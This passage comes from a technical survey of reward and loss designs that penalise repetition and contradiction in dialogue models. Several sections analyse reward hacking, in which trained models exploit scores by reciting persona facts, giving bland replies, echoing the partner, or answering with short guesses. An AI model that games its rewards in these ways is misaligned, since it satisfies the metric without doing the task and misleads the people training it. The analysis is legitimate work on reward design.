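Both rewards use a version of BERT, a pre-trained language model, that the researchers trained further on Dialogue NLI. Song and colleagues' version scored 89.1% on the test pairs, and Mesgar and colleagues' version scored 89.5% on the test pairs and 93.6% on the checked ones.

The results look much worse on replies that a dialogue model generated. Mesgar and colleagues' classifier labelled 87.0% of cases neutral and 1.8% contradictory. Seven human judges read a sample of 100 replies and labelled 38.6% neutral and 17.7% contradictory.

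Those percentages exaggerate the gap, because the classifier labelled each pair of a reply and a persona fact, while the judges labelled each reply once against the whole persona. If every contradictory reply clashes with one fact out of four or five, 17.7% of replies is about 4% of pairs, so the classifier found roughly half as many contradictions as the judges did. The same conversion turns the judges' 43.7% for entailment into about 10% of pairs, close to the classifier's 11.1%, so the shortfall seems to be specific to contradictions.

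Mesgar and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' use of common sense, which the classifier lacked. In one of their examples, the persona includes "my husband is adopted" and the model replies that it isn't married yet. Recognizing the contradiction requires knowing that having a husband means being married. When a classifier labels such a reply neutral, the reward for it is about zero and training does little to discourage it. Training with the reward still reduced the share of replies in which the judges found contradictions from 17.7% to 14.0%.

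Better training data is one remedy. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) introduced a dataset of contradictory dialogues between two people or between a person and a chatbot. Classifiers trained on it detected contradictions far better than those trained on other NLI data. In the same paper, a classifier that compared lines in pairs performed better on unfamiliar kinds of dialogue than one that processed the conversation as a single text.

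### Keeping a record of each speaker

Shi and colleagues tried a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI for their donation system, but its performance was limited, possibly because persuasion differs so much from the small talk in Persona-Chat. They relied instead on the conversation record that their repetition detector also uses.

The record consists of two profiles, one for the user and one for the system, each a list of keys and values. Classifiers label what each turn does, such as proposing or refusing a donation. If the system proposes a donation and the classifiers label the user's next turn a refusal, the user's profile gets the entry "want_to_donate: No". The detector then extracts the values that each candidate reply implies and compares them with the profiles. "Thanks for your donation" implies "want_to_donate: Yes", so the detector labels it inconsistent. It flagged 6.6% of candidates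 as inconsistent.

Because the user has a profile too, this method catches the clashes with the user that Welleck and colleagues' pairs leave out. But it checks only five keys, which experts chose by looking for frequent questions in human conversations, so it misses contradictions about anything else. The classifiers that fill in the profiles, whose F1 scores are below 0.7, can also cause errors. The detector won't penalise the misplaced thanks if they miss the refusal, and it will penalise an appropriate thank-you if they mistake a hesitant yes for a refusal.

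A newer system, *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), removes the fixed list. It uses a language model to extract triples from every turn and add them to a growing graph. The language model also marks each fact as exclusive (only one value can hold) or additive (several can), so two birthplaces would clash but two hobbies would not. Another mark separates statements from advice and hypotheticals, so that "if I lived in Ohio" does not count as a claim to live there.

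Fixed rules then compare the new facts with the old ones. A direct negation of an earlier fact counts as a contradiction with confidence 0.95, a changed number with 0.92, and an opposite, such as "increases" after "decreases", with 0.88. For exclusive facts, confidence rises as the two values become less alike. The turn's score for logical coherence is 1 minus the highest confidence found, so a direct negation gives a score of 0.05.

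Shil and Samui argue that classifiers which read whole sentences tend to miss a changed number, because the other words stay the same. Their rules would catch a speaker who says water boils at 100°C in one turn and at 90°C in another. But the rules depend on what the language model extracts. If it marks a job as exclusive, the rules will penalize a nurse for saying she also teaches. If it marks the job as additive, they won't penalize the lawyer in Welleck and colleagues' example for later saying he is a doctor.

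### Language models as judges

Many recent designs ask a language model whether a line is consistent with what came before, instead of using a special classifier and a record. Abdulhai and colleagues define such a judge as a function $J(x, y)$, which is 1 if the line $y$ is consistent with the reference $x$ and 0 otherwise. They expected a general model to notice subtle contradictions that a trained classifier would miss, and they argue that checking a line against a fixed reference is much easier than writing consistent dialogue.

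How well this works depends heavily on the judge. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 500 dialogues. In half of the dialogues, one speaker's reply contradicted something they had said earlier. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Contradictory dialogues caught | Consistent dialogues wrongly flagged |
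| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 63.6% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.8% | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 94.4% | 88% |

Llama caught the most contradictions because it flagged nearly everything. If used as a reward, its verdicts would be close to a constant penalty with some noise.

Even GPT-5's error rates would be a problem in training, where contradictions are much rarer than in a balanced test. If 50 of 1,000 replies contained a contradiction, a judge with GPT-5's error rates would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag 76 of the other 950. Nearly two thirds of the penalties would fall on consistent replies. Training can average out random errors, but not errors that repeatedly affect the same kind of reply.

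The judge also needs the full conversation. Lewis and colleagues built a pipeline that splits each turn into separate claims and checks them against claims stored from earlier turns. With this pipeline, GPT-5 caught only 15.2% of contradictions without the full dialogue in its prompts and 86.4% with it. In one dialogue, a speaker mentioned a brother who lived out of town and later a brother who lived in the city. These claims are compatible in isolation, because the speaker could have two brothers, but the conversation made it clear that there was only one.

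### Contradictions far apart in a conversation

Most contradictions in long conversations are between lines that are far apart, so a judge may have to search hundreds of turns. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) tested this with realistic chats of 369 to 689 turns. The judge received a draft message and had to decide whether it contradicted what the recipient had said. Panda works for MindTwin, which sells a memory system included in the test, but published the items and every output.

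With the whole transcript in the prompt, a Claude model and GPT-4o each caught 95% of the contradictions, and a Gemini model caught 92%. Length did not seem to hurt when the model could read everything. Claude caught all 13 contradictions in conversations of more than 620 turns. Systems that first searched the history for relevant turns did worse as it grew. With Gemini as the judge, they caught 84% of the contradictions in shorter conversations and 62% in longer ones. Thirteen cases are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that the search was missing the relevant turn.

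*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) found much the same at far greater distances. It planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in machine-written stories, with up to about 101,000 words between the two statements, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Neither the distance nor the length of the story predicted whether the judge found the contradiction.

Both tests used unusually clear contradictions. The statements planted in the stories were explicit and made sense on their own. Panda began with 74 drafts meant to contradict the record, but two human annotators agreed on only 36 of them, and 38 remained after discussion, so the judges were never tested on the cases that people found hardest. Some of the drafts also had telltale wording. GPT-4o flagged 71% of the contradictory ones without seeing any of the conversation, compared with 15% of the ordinary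 consistent ones.

An earlier test on documents had less encouraging results. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 89.3% accuracy when two documents contradicted each other. When the contradictory statements were in the same document, accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 45.6% across models and prompts. The models were older and the test didn't use dialogue, but the results suggest that finding which two statements to compare can be harder than comparing them.

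### Changes of mind and corrections

People change their minds, and a detector that compares statements without allowing for this will penalise them. Panda separates a true contradiction, which the speaker leaves unexplained, from several cases that resemble one. A speaker may acknowledge the change ("I know I said never, but..."). A later fact may replace an earlier one, as when someone moves house. Two facts may both hold, such as enjoying painting and enjoying pottery. Or a statement may only hint at a change, as when someone who has sworn never to move back to Europe misses Sweden in winter.

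The *TWIST* test includes 62 drafts that look contradictory but are consistent, some because they acknowledge a change of position. The table shows how the judges handled these drafts, first with the whole transcript and then with only the turns relevant to the draft.

| Judge | Whole transcript: contradictions caught | Whole transcript: lookalikes wrongly flagged | Relevant turns only: contradictions caught | Relevant turns only: lookalikes wrongly flagged |
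| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 95% | 8% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini | 92% | 10% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 63% | 100% | 58% |

Seeing only the relevant turns made every contradiction easy to catch, as expected, because Panda had kept only items whose evidence was clear by itself. But it also made Claude far more likely to object to a harmless draft. A reward that shows its judge only a pair of sentences, to avoid processing the whole conversation, risks the same kind of error. GPT-4o flagged most of the harmless lookalikes with or without the rest of the conversation, so more context doesn't fix the problem for some judges.

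A record of the conversation can handle changes more directly. In one of Shi and colleagues' transcripts, the user says she can't give anything at the moment and later offers 50 cents. Once the profile has changed from No to Yes, the system can thank her without penalty. Shil and Samui's system looks for phrases that signal a revision. In their example, a user gives a coffee brand the slogan "Fueling your day" and then asks to change it to "Relax and unwind". The system leaves the old slogan out of the comparison for that turn, so the assistant can use the new one freely.

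Those provisions cover changes that come from the user, but the model may also need to correct itself. Suppose the model playing Ethan had noticed its error and said that he grew up in Wisconsin. That reply would agree with the persona but contradict his earlier line about the Pacific Northwest. A score based only on earlier lines would penalise the correction and give full marks to another story about search and rescue. Shi and colleagues' detector has a similar problem, because it also checks candidates against the system's own profile.

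However, excusing every announced change would be too lenient. A model may apologise and clearly announce a change when it abandons a correct answer because the user replied "You are wrong!" This differs from a proper correction because the user gave the model no reason to change its answer.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) applies that distinction to users' opinions, calling a change revision if new evidence caused it and drift if the model merely nudged the user towards it. The paper tested how well seven older models could estimate a user's views over 10 to 50 sessions, and concluded that models that resist drift also miss real revisions. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for tracking revisions and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

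The evidence for this trade-off is weak. It appears among the three strongest models, but among the other four, those that scored higher on one measure also scored higher on the other. The drift score also has a problem. It multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's recorded view, so if the user's view has not changed, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score, however much its own estimate has changed.

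Another of Myakala and colleagues' measures avoids this problem. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model's estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the smallest Llama model 0.19. A designer could apply the same comparison to a model's own statements, and penalise a change only when nothing in the conversation had given the model a reason for it. The detector would then have to recognise good reasons as well as contradictions, and none of the accuracy figures above measure how well it recognises good reasons.

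## What each score teaches alone, and how scores are combined

Each score in the last two sections measures one fault, and a model trained on a single score can avoid that fault by committing another. Mesgar and colleagues showed this in the clearest controlled test, training the same dialogue model on four scores separately and then on a weighted sum of all four. The study dates from 2020 and used a small model, the original GPT with about 117 million parameters, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the direction in which each score pushed the model follows mostly from the score's formula, and designers still use similar formulas.

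### One score at a time

The model had already learned from the human conversations in Persona-Chat. In the reinforcement learning stage it wrote replies of up to 20 tokens, and a program scored each finished reply in four ways:

- **Persona consistency** ($R_1$) is the mean formula from the previous section, which counts contradictions double.
- **Topical coherence** ($R_2$) is the cosine similarity between the reply and the partner's last message.
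- **Fluency** ($R_3$) is $(4 - \text{NLL})/4$, where NLL is a language model's average loss per token on the reply, capped at 4. Predictable replies score high.
- **Non-repetition** ($R_4$) is 1 minus the share of tokens that repeat the one just before.

The table shows the results when only one score counted. The classifier used for $R_1$ assigned the labels by comparing each reply with each persona fact separately. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out the neutral labels.

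| Trained only on | Repeated words | Entails the fact | Neutral | Contradicts the fact | Contradictions among non-neutral labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona consistency | 36.20% | 34.02% | 64.62% | 1.36% | 4% |
| Topical coherence | 13.36% | 12.24% | 86.34% | 1.42% | 10% |
| Fluency | 12.21% | 0.46% | 99.35% | 0.20% | 30% |
| Non-repetition | 1.62% | 3.53% | 95.90% | 0.57% | 14% |
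| All four, weighted | 9.61% | 14.14% | 84.54% | 1.32% | 9% |

With persona consistency as the only reward, the model recited its persona. Given the fact "i like hunting", it answered both a greeting and a question about hobbies by repeating the word "hunting" five times. As an aircraft mechanic, it kept telling its partner that it fixed airplanes, whatever the partner said. The classifier counted these replies as successes. The entailment rate was 34%, so with four or five facts per persona, the average reply entailed about one and a half of them.

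The non-repetition reward nearly eliminated repeated words, but almost every label was neutral. The model had stopped talking about itself, although the reward did not depend on whether it did.

Fluency training, whose reward ignores the persona completely, gave the fewest contradictions, at 0.20%, but entailments fell to 0.46%. Replies rarely had any bearing on a persona fact, and about 30% of those that did contradicted it. Persona training produced nearly seven times as many contradictions, but they made up only 4% of its non-neutral labels. A low contradiction rate can therefore come from a consistent speaker or from one who says nothing about themselves.

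### The weighted sum and its results

Mesgar and colleagues combined the scores as

$$R = 0.40\,R_1 + 0.16\,R_2 + 0.22\,R_3 + 0.22\,R_4.$$

To choose the weights, they tried 30 settings and measured the word overlap between the resulting replies and human replies in held-out conversations, again using an F1 score, here out of 100. The chosen weights scored 20.75, compared with 18.27 for four equal weights and 16.34 for persona consistency alone.

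The exact weights are not very reliable. Two settings differed only in the fluency weight, 0.15 versus 0.20, yet their F1 scores were 20.25 and 17.64. That gap is larger than the gap between the best setting and most of the other mixed settings, so much of the ranking may be noise. The criterion also favours persona talk, because the crowdworkers who wrote the human replies were told to get to know each other. A customer-service system tuned in the same way would presumably put much less weight on $R_1$.

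The human judges labelled the model's replies to the same 100 messages before and after this training. The share of consistent replies rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, while neutral replies fell to 33.3% and contradictory replies fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. Plausibility ratings, which covered grammar, coherence and lack of repetition, rose from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5.

Consistency improved, but by less than the nine-point rise suggests. Judges could call a reply consistent only if it was also relevant to a persona fact, so more than half of the rise came from replies that had been neutral. Contradictions fell by about four per hundred replies.

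It also hides changes in both directions. About half of the contradictory replies became consistent, but 15% of the consistent ones became contradictory. The judges' figures imply that roughly 10 of the 14 contradictory replies after training were to messages that the earlier model had answered without a contradiction. Some of this is chance, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. Mesgar and colleagues suggest two further causes: classifier errors, and high coherence and fluency scores that outweighed a low $R_1$.

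### How "I don't know" can win

Mesgar and colleagues expected the sum to discourage generic replies. They argue that "I don't know" is very fluent but that the persona score discourages it because no persona fact entails it. The formula only weakly supports this, because a neutral reply earns $R_1 = 0$, so it misses a small bonus but isn't penalized.

In this example, the mechanic's persona has four facts: fixing airplanes, preferring vinyl records, driving junk cars, and believing that hard work can fix the world. The partner asks, "Do you have any plans for the weekend?" The scores below are invented, except the relevant reply's fluency of 0.42, which is the value for an average human line under the language model that Mesgar and colleagues used.

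| Reply | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_3$ | $R_4$ | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Airplanes airplanes airplanes airplanes." | 0.225 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| "I fix airplanes. I fix airplanes." | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| "I'm going to look for some old records." | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "I'm working at the bank all weekend." | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

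The sum removes the crudest recital, because the repeated word lowers both its fluency and non-repetition scores. The contradiction also scores well below the harmless replies. But the recital in full sentences gets the full non-repetition score, because no word directly follows itself. Its total almost equals that of the relevant reply, and "I don't know" scores higher than both.

With these weights, the bland reply wins whenever

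$$0.22\,\Delta R_3 > 0.40\,R_1 + 0.16\,\Delta R_2,$$

where $R_1$ is the relevant reply's persona score, $\Delta R_3$ is the bland reply's lead in fluency, and $\Delta R_2$ is its deficit in coherence. Here the left side is 0.095 and the right side 0.076. A fluency lead of 0.35 would be enough, which means that each token of the bland reply is about four times as probable as each token of the relevant one. Stock phrases can easily be that predictable.

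In the training run, neutral replies became less common, so the persona bonus evidently outweighed the fluency advantage on average. Persona-Chat makes the bonus easier to earn because partners keep asking about things the persona covers. When a partner asks about something else, the model can either change the subject and recite a persona fact to earn the bonus, or give a bland reply without it.

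The sum can also reward Deborah's habit of repeating her partner. An exact copy of the partner's message has the maximum coherence score of 1, and $R_4$ measures repetition only within the reply. With a fluency of 0.5, a copy of the question about the weekend would score 0.49 in total, slightly more than the reply about records. The insurance system of Kirti and colleagues may have the same weakness, because it rewards similarity to the conversation, especially to the user's latest turn, and its repetition term compares the reply only with the system's own previous reply.

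### Minimums, products and tiers

A weighted sum lets a high score offset a low one. Several other rules limit this, and the next table applies four of them to the same invented scores.

| Reply | Minimum | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, $R_1$ rescaled | Checks, then coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Airplanes airplanes airplanes airplanes." | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0 |
| "I fix airplanes. I fix airplanes." | **0.23** | **0.461** | 0.62 | 0 |
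| "I'm going to look for some old records." | 0.15 | 0.458 | 0.68 | **0.70** |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | **0.76** | 0.60 |
| "I'm working at the bank all weekend." | −0.40 | undefined | 0.63 | 0 |

Taking the minimum is the strictest rule, because only the worst score counts. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* uses it for game characters, taking the lowest of three pass-or-fail scores for format, length and non-repetition. This works because an ordinary good reply can pass all three. But such a reply entails at most one persona fact in four, so when the persona consistency score $R_1$ is included, it is usually the lowest. Using the minimum then amounts to training on persona consistency alone, and the recital again ranks first.

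A product behaves similarly but more smoothly. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, uses the geometric mean of $N$ scores, $R = (\prod_i r_i)^{1/N}$. Its slope with respect to score $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_j} = \frac{R}{N r_j},$$

so the lowest score offers the largest gain. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.30. Adding 0.1 to the low score raises it to 0.42, while adding 0.1 to the high score raises it only to 0.32. *C-MORAL* also describes a soft minimum, which keeps some slope on every score but concentrates nearly all of it on the worst.

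Multiplying scores requires that none be negative, but $R_1$ can fall to −2. Without rescaling, it also gives every neutral reply a product of zero, even a friendly question such as "How was your day?" Rescaling $R_1$ to run from 0 to 1 fixes this, but a neutral reply then gets an $R_1$ of 0.67, and a reply that clearly contradicts one fact still gets 0.53. As a result, "I don't know" ranks first by a wider margin than before, and the contradictory reply scores close to the relevant one.

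The last column turns three of the scores into checks. A reply gets zero if it contradicts the persona, repeats a three-word phrase, or scores below 0.3 for fluency; otherwise it gets its coherence score. This is the only one of the five rules that ranks the relevant reply first, because reciting facts or being more fluent than the cut-off requires no longer raises the reward. However, a reply that echoed the partner's question would win with a coherence score of 1 unless the repetition check also covered the conversation so far.

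A tiered, or lexicographic, reward ranks goals by importance, and lower goals count only once the higher ones are met. Shi and colleagues' donation system uses a simple version. Persuasion earns extra reward only if the reply passes the detectors, so it can't make up for a contradiction they catch.

Tiered rewards are easy to get wrong, as *EvoIdeator* (2026) shows. It trains a model to propose scientific ideas and grades them on a checklist of five primary and four secondary points. If an idea meets at least four primary points, its reward is the number of primary points it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total over all nine. An idea that meets every primary point earns 5, while one that misses two of them but meets all the secondary points earns 7. The formula was meant to give weaker ideas more guidance early in training, but as published it can give a higher reward for meeting fewer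 primary points. Adding 4 to the reward of every idea that meets at least four primary points would fix this.

### Easy scores crowd out hard ones

Even a sensible rule can go wrong when one score is much easier to earn than another. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a model with two main options. The "easy" option always earns the easy reward and earns the hard one with probability $\eta$. The "hard" option earns both with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns the hard reward alone with probability $\rho$. If each reward is worth 1 and the designer adds them, the expected totals are

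$$\text{easy: } 1 + \eta, \qquad \text{hard: } 2\eta + (1-\eta)\rho.$$

The difference is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, which is positive unless one of the probabilities is 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the hard option succeeds at the hard task 91% of the time but still scores lower, 1.01 to 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that training then moves all the probability to the easy option, even if the hard one starts out more likely.

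In dialogue, avoiding repeated words is much easier than saying something relevant, new and true to the persona. Li and colleagues tested combined rewards on mathematics and programming rather than dialogue. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens. When only correctness counted, the model solved 63.4% of problems within four attempts. Adding the two rewards together lowered that to 22.0% and shortened the average answer to nine tokens, which left room only for a guess. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 did no better, at 21.3%. Using the lower of the two rewards didn't help either, at 21.9%, because a lucky guess is both short and correct.

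Small weights fail partly because of the training method. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many recent systems use, samples several replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the mechanic model produces four neutral replies with fluency scores of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, and the other scores are equal. After weighting by 0.22, the rewards differ by at most 0.013. Normalising turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and a weight of 0.01 would give the same values. Whenever the hard score is equal across the group, the easy score's weight cancels out. Mesgar and colleagues did not normalise rewards this way, so reusing their weights with GRPO would not give the same balance.

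Wang and colleagues found a related problem in negotiations, where a language-model judge can give different goal scores to nearly identical dialogues. Their system therefore uses the goal score only when its variance exceeds a set threshold. Below that threshold, it rewards the reply for following the planned strategy.

Another response is to normalise each score separately before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) does this because the score that varies most dominates training in an ordinary sum. The paper reports that the method consistently avoided reward hacking in translation and instruction-following tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, it collapsed like the plain sum, solving 21.7% of problems. Normalising stops a score from dominating because of its scale, but it doesn't make the hard score easier to earn.

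What worked better was to pay the easy reward only after success on the hard one. With $R_P$ for correctness, $R_A$ for brevity and $\lambda = 1$, Li and colleagues use

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct short answer 1. Trained with this reward, the model solved 58.1% of problems, with answers 44% shorter than under correctness alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found much the same with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on a hard mathematics test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. These figures are for their own training method, which also normalises each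 score separately.

Dialogue has no obvious candidate for the hard reward, because a program can't check whether a reply was worth saying as it can check a mathematical answer. If the designer made persona entailment the condition, a reply that only recited the persona would satisfy it and collect the other rewards too. Li and colleagues choose the condition by training briefly on each reward alone and taking the one that changes the model's starting behaviour least. Mesgar and colleagues' single-score runs resemble these trials, and a model reduced to saying "hunting" has probably changed a lot. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a reward is right.

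### Two recent rewards for role-play

Role-playing models are still trained with weighted sums, though the scores being added have changed. *Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the model state, before it answers, which aspects of the character matter in the current turn, such as memory, emotion or worldview. The reward gives a weight of 0.4 to naming the right aspects, 0.2 to describing them as annotators did, and 0.2 to sharing words with a reference reply. The method normalises each score within groups of similar characters before adding the scores together, so that easy characters don't dominate.

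This reward does not directly penalise repetition or contradiction, but a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 3.94 to 4.44 out of 5 for memory consistency after training on 650 examples. Its score for human-likeness fell from 3.12 to 3.03. The reward's aspects match the categories of the benchmark that supplied both the training examples and this test, which may explain part of the gain. On a separate benchmark of social understanding, the model's average rose from 0.727 to 0.769.

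A follow-up paper, *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), addresses the bland reply more directly. Ordinary GRPO compares replies only with each other, so if all of them are out of character, the least bad one still gets a positive signal. CRPO compares style scores with the character's own past scores. It also adds a generic reply to each group as an example of what to avoid, which the model writes without seeing the character description. A neutral style then scores below the group average instead of getting a zero that carries no penalty.

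On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised the average over all 13 measures from 3.70 to 4.04, or to 3.94 without the generic reply. However, engagement fell from 3.27 to 3.13 and human-likeness from 3.45 to 3.30. Both were even lower without the generic reply, so including it seems to have reduced these declines but not prevented them.

### Why the two penalties pull apart

Restating something is the safest way to stay consistent. If an earlier line contradicted nothing, an exact repeat normally won't either, but a new claim might clash with anything the speaker has said. If, for illustration, each new claim had an independent 1% chance of clashing with any given earlier claim, the tenth claim would have a 9% chance of contradicting something, and the fiftieth would have a 39% chance. The penalty for repetition also gets harder to avoid as the dialogue goes on, because there are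 more earlier lines to resemble.

The persona score adds its own pressure. Suppose a statement about the persona has a probability $p$ of contradicting a fact and otherwise entails one, and the classifier is equally confident either way. With contradictions weighted by $\beta$, the statement raises the expected score only if $(1-p) - \beta p > 0$, or

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, the cut-off is one third, so a model that is wrong more often than that scores better by staying neutral. A model that can copy a fact from its persona has a $p$ close to zero. Raising $\beta$ to discourage contradictions therefore also makes copying persona facts and staying silent more attractive compared with saying something new.

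Neutral replies satisfy both the repetition and inconsistency penalties. The model trained only on the non-repetition reward produced fewer than half as many contradictions as the one trained only on the persona reward, because it hardly mentioned its persona. The two penalties conflict only when the model's replies include statements about itself.

How a model games a consistency reward depends on how the designer scores consistency. Rewarding entailment, as Mesgar and colleagues do, favours restating the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues train on one consistency score at a time, with a judge that answers only yes or no. A neutral line presumably counts as consistent, so their reward gives the model no reason to recite its persona or even mention it.

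The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes game characters trained with a reward that covers repetition but not consistency. The table compares scores out of 100 before and after reinforcement learning, for general characters and for characters from one fictional world.

| Model and characters | Diversity | Persona consistency | Memory consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
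| 8 billion parameters, general | 85.2 → 94.9 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 82.4 → 80.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, one world | 88.1 → 98.0 | 90.9 → 90.6 | 75.0 → 68.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, general | 85.2 → 93.4 | 80.1 → 81.2 | 73.2 → 67.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, one world | 84.9 → 95.9 | 86.8 → 84.7 | 56.3 → 60.7 |

Diversity rose every time, which is expected because the test uses almost the same formula as the reward. Persona consistency hardly changed. Memory consistency, which depends on recalling facts from earlier in the conversation, fell in three of the four comparisons. A penalty on overlap may discourage characters from returning to what they have said, which could explain the drop. But the memory score depends on a single checklist item per conversation, and for the fictional world it varied by 4 to 14 points between runs, so the pattern could be due to chance.

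A designer can ease the conflict by rewarding the model for consulting the earlier conversation instead of restating it. In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026), the model identifies the earlier turns that its answer depends on before it answers. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, for finding all the necessary turns and no irrelevant ones, and for matching a reference answer in meaning. The model can use an old fact without repeating the sentence that contained it, and "I don't know" fails unless it matches the reference. The method needs a reference answer and a list of the relevant turns for every training example, which open-ended chat rarely provides.

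## Applying the penalty in the reward, in the loss or at output

A detector can act in the reward, in the training loss or at output. In the reward, it scores the policy's replies, and reinforcement learning makes low-scoring replies less likely. In the loss, it marks text, and training directly lowers the probability of that text. At output, it discards flagged replies before the user sees them, without changing the model. For example, if a system thanks a user for a donation the user has refused, the reward for that reply could be −2, a loss would lower the probability of its words, and a filter would send a different reply.

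A filter can only choose among replies the model already produces. Training changes what the model produces, so it can remove a fault from the model itself, but it can also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Lowering the probability of particular words

The best-known loss of this kind comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. At each position $t$, a program picks a set $C_t$ of negative candidates, words the model should not produce there. The loss is

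$$L_t = -\log p(w_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr).$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the human's word $w_t$. The second, the unlikelihood term, grows as the model gives more probability to a negative candidate, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

In the lawyer example, swapping the probabilities of "attorney" (0.3) and "doctor" (0.1) left the loss at 0.51. With "doctor" as a negative candidate and $\alpha = 1$, the swap raises the loss from 0.62 to 0.87.

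Welleck and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which words to penalise. The token-level version works on human text and penalises every word that has already appeared, except the one the human used next. In the sequence-level version, the model writes its own continuation, and the loss penalises the words in any phrase that repeats. The table shows the share of repeated 4-grams when the models continued Wikipedia articles. Greedy search always takes the most probable next word, while beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones.

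| Training | Greedy search | Beam search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both over the original model 82% of the time. When the original model used random sampling or a block on repeated 4-grams, that preference fell to about 60%, and neither result was statistically significant.

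*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied unlikelihood loss to conversation. On persona chats, the loss cut copying from the context from 11.3% of n-grams to 3.5%, and repetition within a reply from 2.1% to 0.2%. In conversations about Wikipedia articles, penalising only the copying cut it from 44.1% to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Reducing one fault through the loss can therefore make another worse, as it can with a single reward. The right target for copying was not zero, since people in those conversations copied 16.0% of their n-grams.

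A third version addresses sameness across conversations by penalising words that appear more often in the model's recent output than in human text. The most common words, which make up 40% of human text, made up 49.1% of the model's output. The strongest penalty lowered this to 39.9%, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting human replies.

To reduce contradictions, Li and colleagues took labelled pairs from Dialogue NLI and penalised every word of the contradictory line. They measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which is lower for text to which the model assigns higher probability. Before this training, perplexity was 12.5 for contradictory lines and 36.7 for neutral ones, so the model rated contradictions as more probable. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the many words that contradictory lines share with the earlier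 line. Training raised perplexity to 248.9 for contradictory lines and 39.4 for neutral ones. Given one line of each kind, the model favoured the neutral one 78% of the time, up from 18%.

With a full conversation as context, the gain was smaller, from about 37% to 70%. All these tests measure which of two given lines the model assigns a higher probability, not how often it contradicts itself in the lines it generates.

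### Whether word penalties make text incoherent

In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) object that penalising contradictions word by word can make replies incoherent. They cite Shi and colleagues, who say only that changing the training loss "may lead to uninterpretable behaviors". Neither paper tests the claim, though it has a plausible mechanism.

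When a loss takes probability from one word, other words must gain it, and the unlikelihood term does not specify which. According to Welleck and colleagues' own analysis, an update raises every other word, sensible or not, when $\alpha = 1$ and a single negative candidate holds more than half the probability. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also criticizes unlikelihood training for promoting irrelevant words.

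The penalty also affects words that aren't wrong. If a speaker has said "I have two dogs", penalizing the contradictory line "I have no dogs" lowers the probability of all four words, though only "no" is wrong. This happens whether the penalty is applied in the loss or as a reward of −2 for the whole reply. Both methods rely on good replies that contain the same words to raise their probability again, so this part of the objection gives no reason to prefer a reward.

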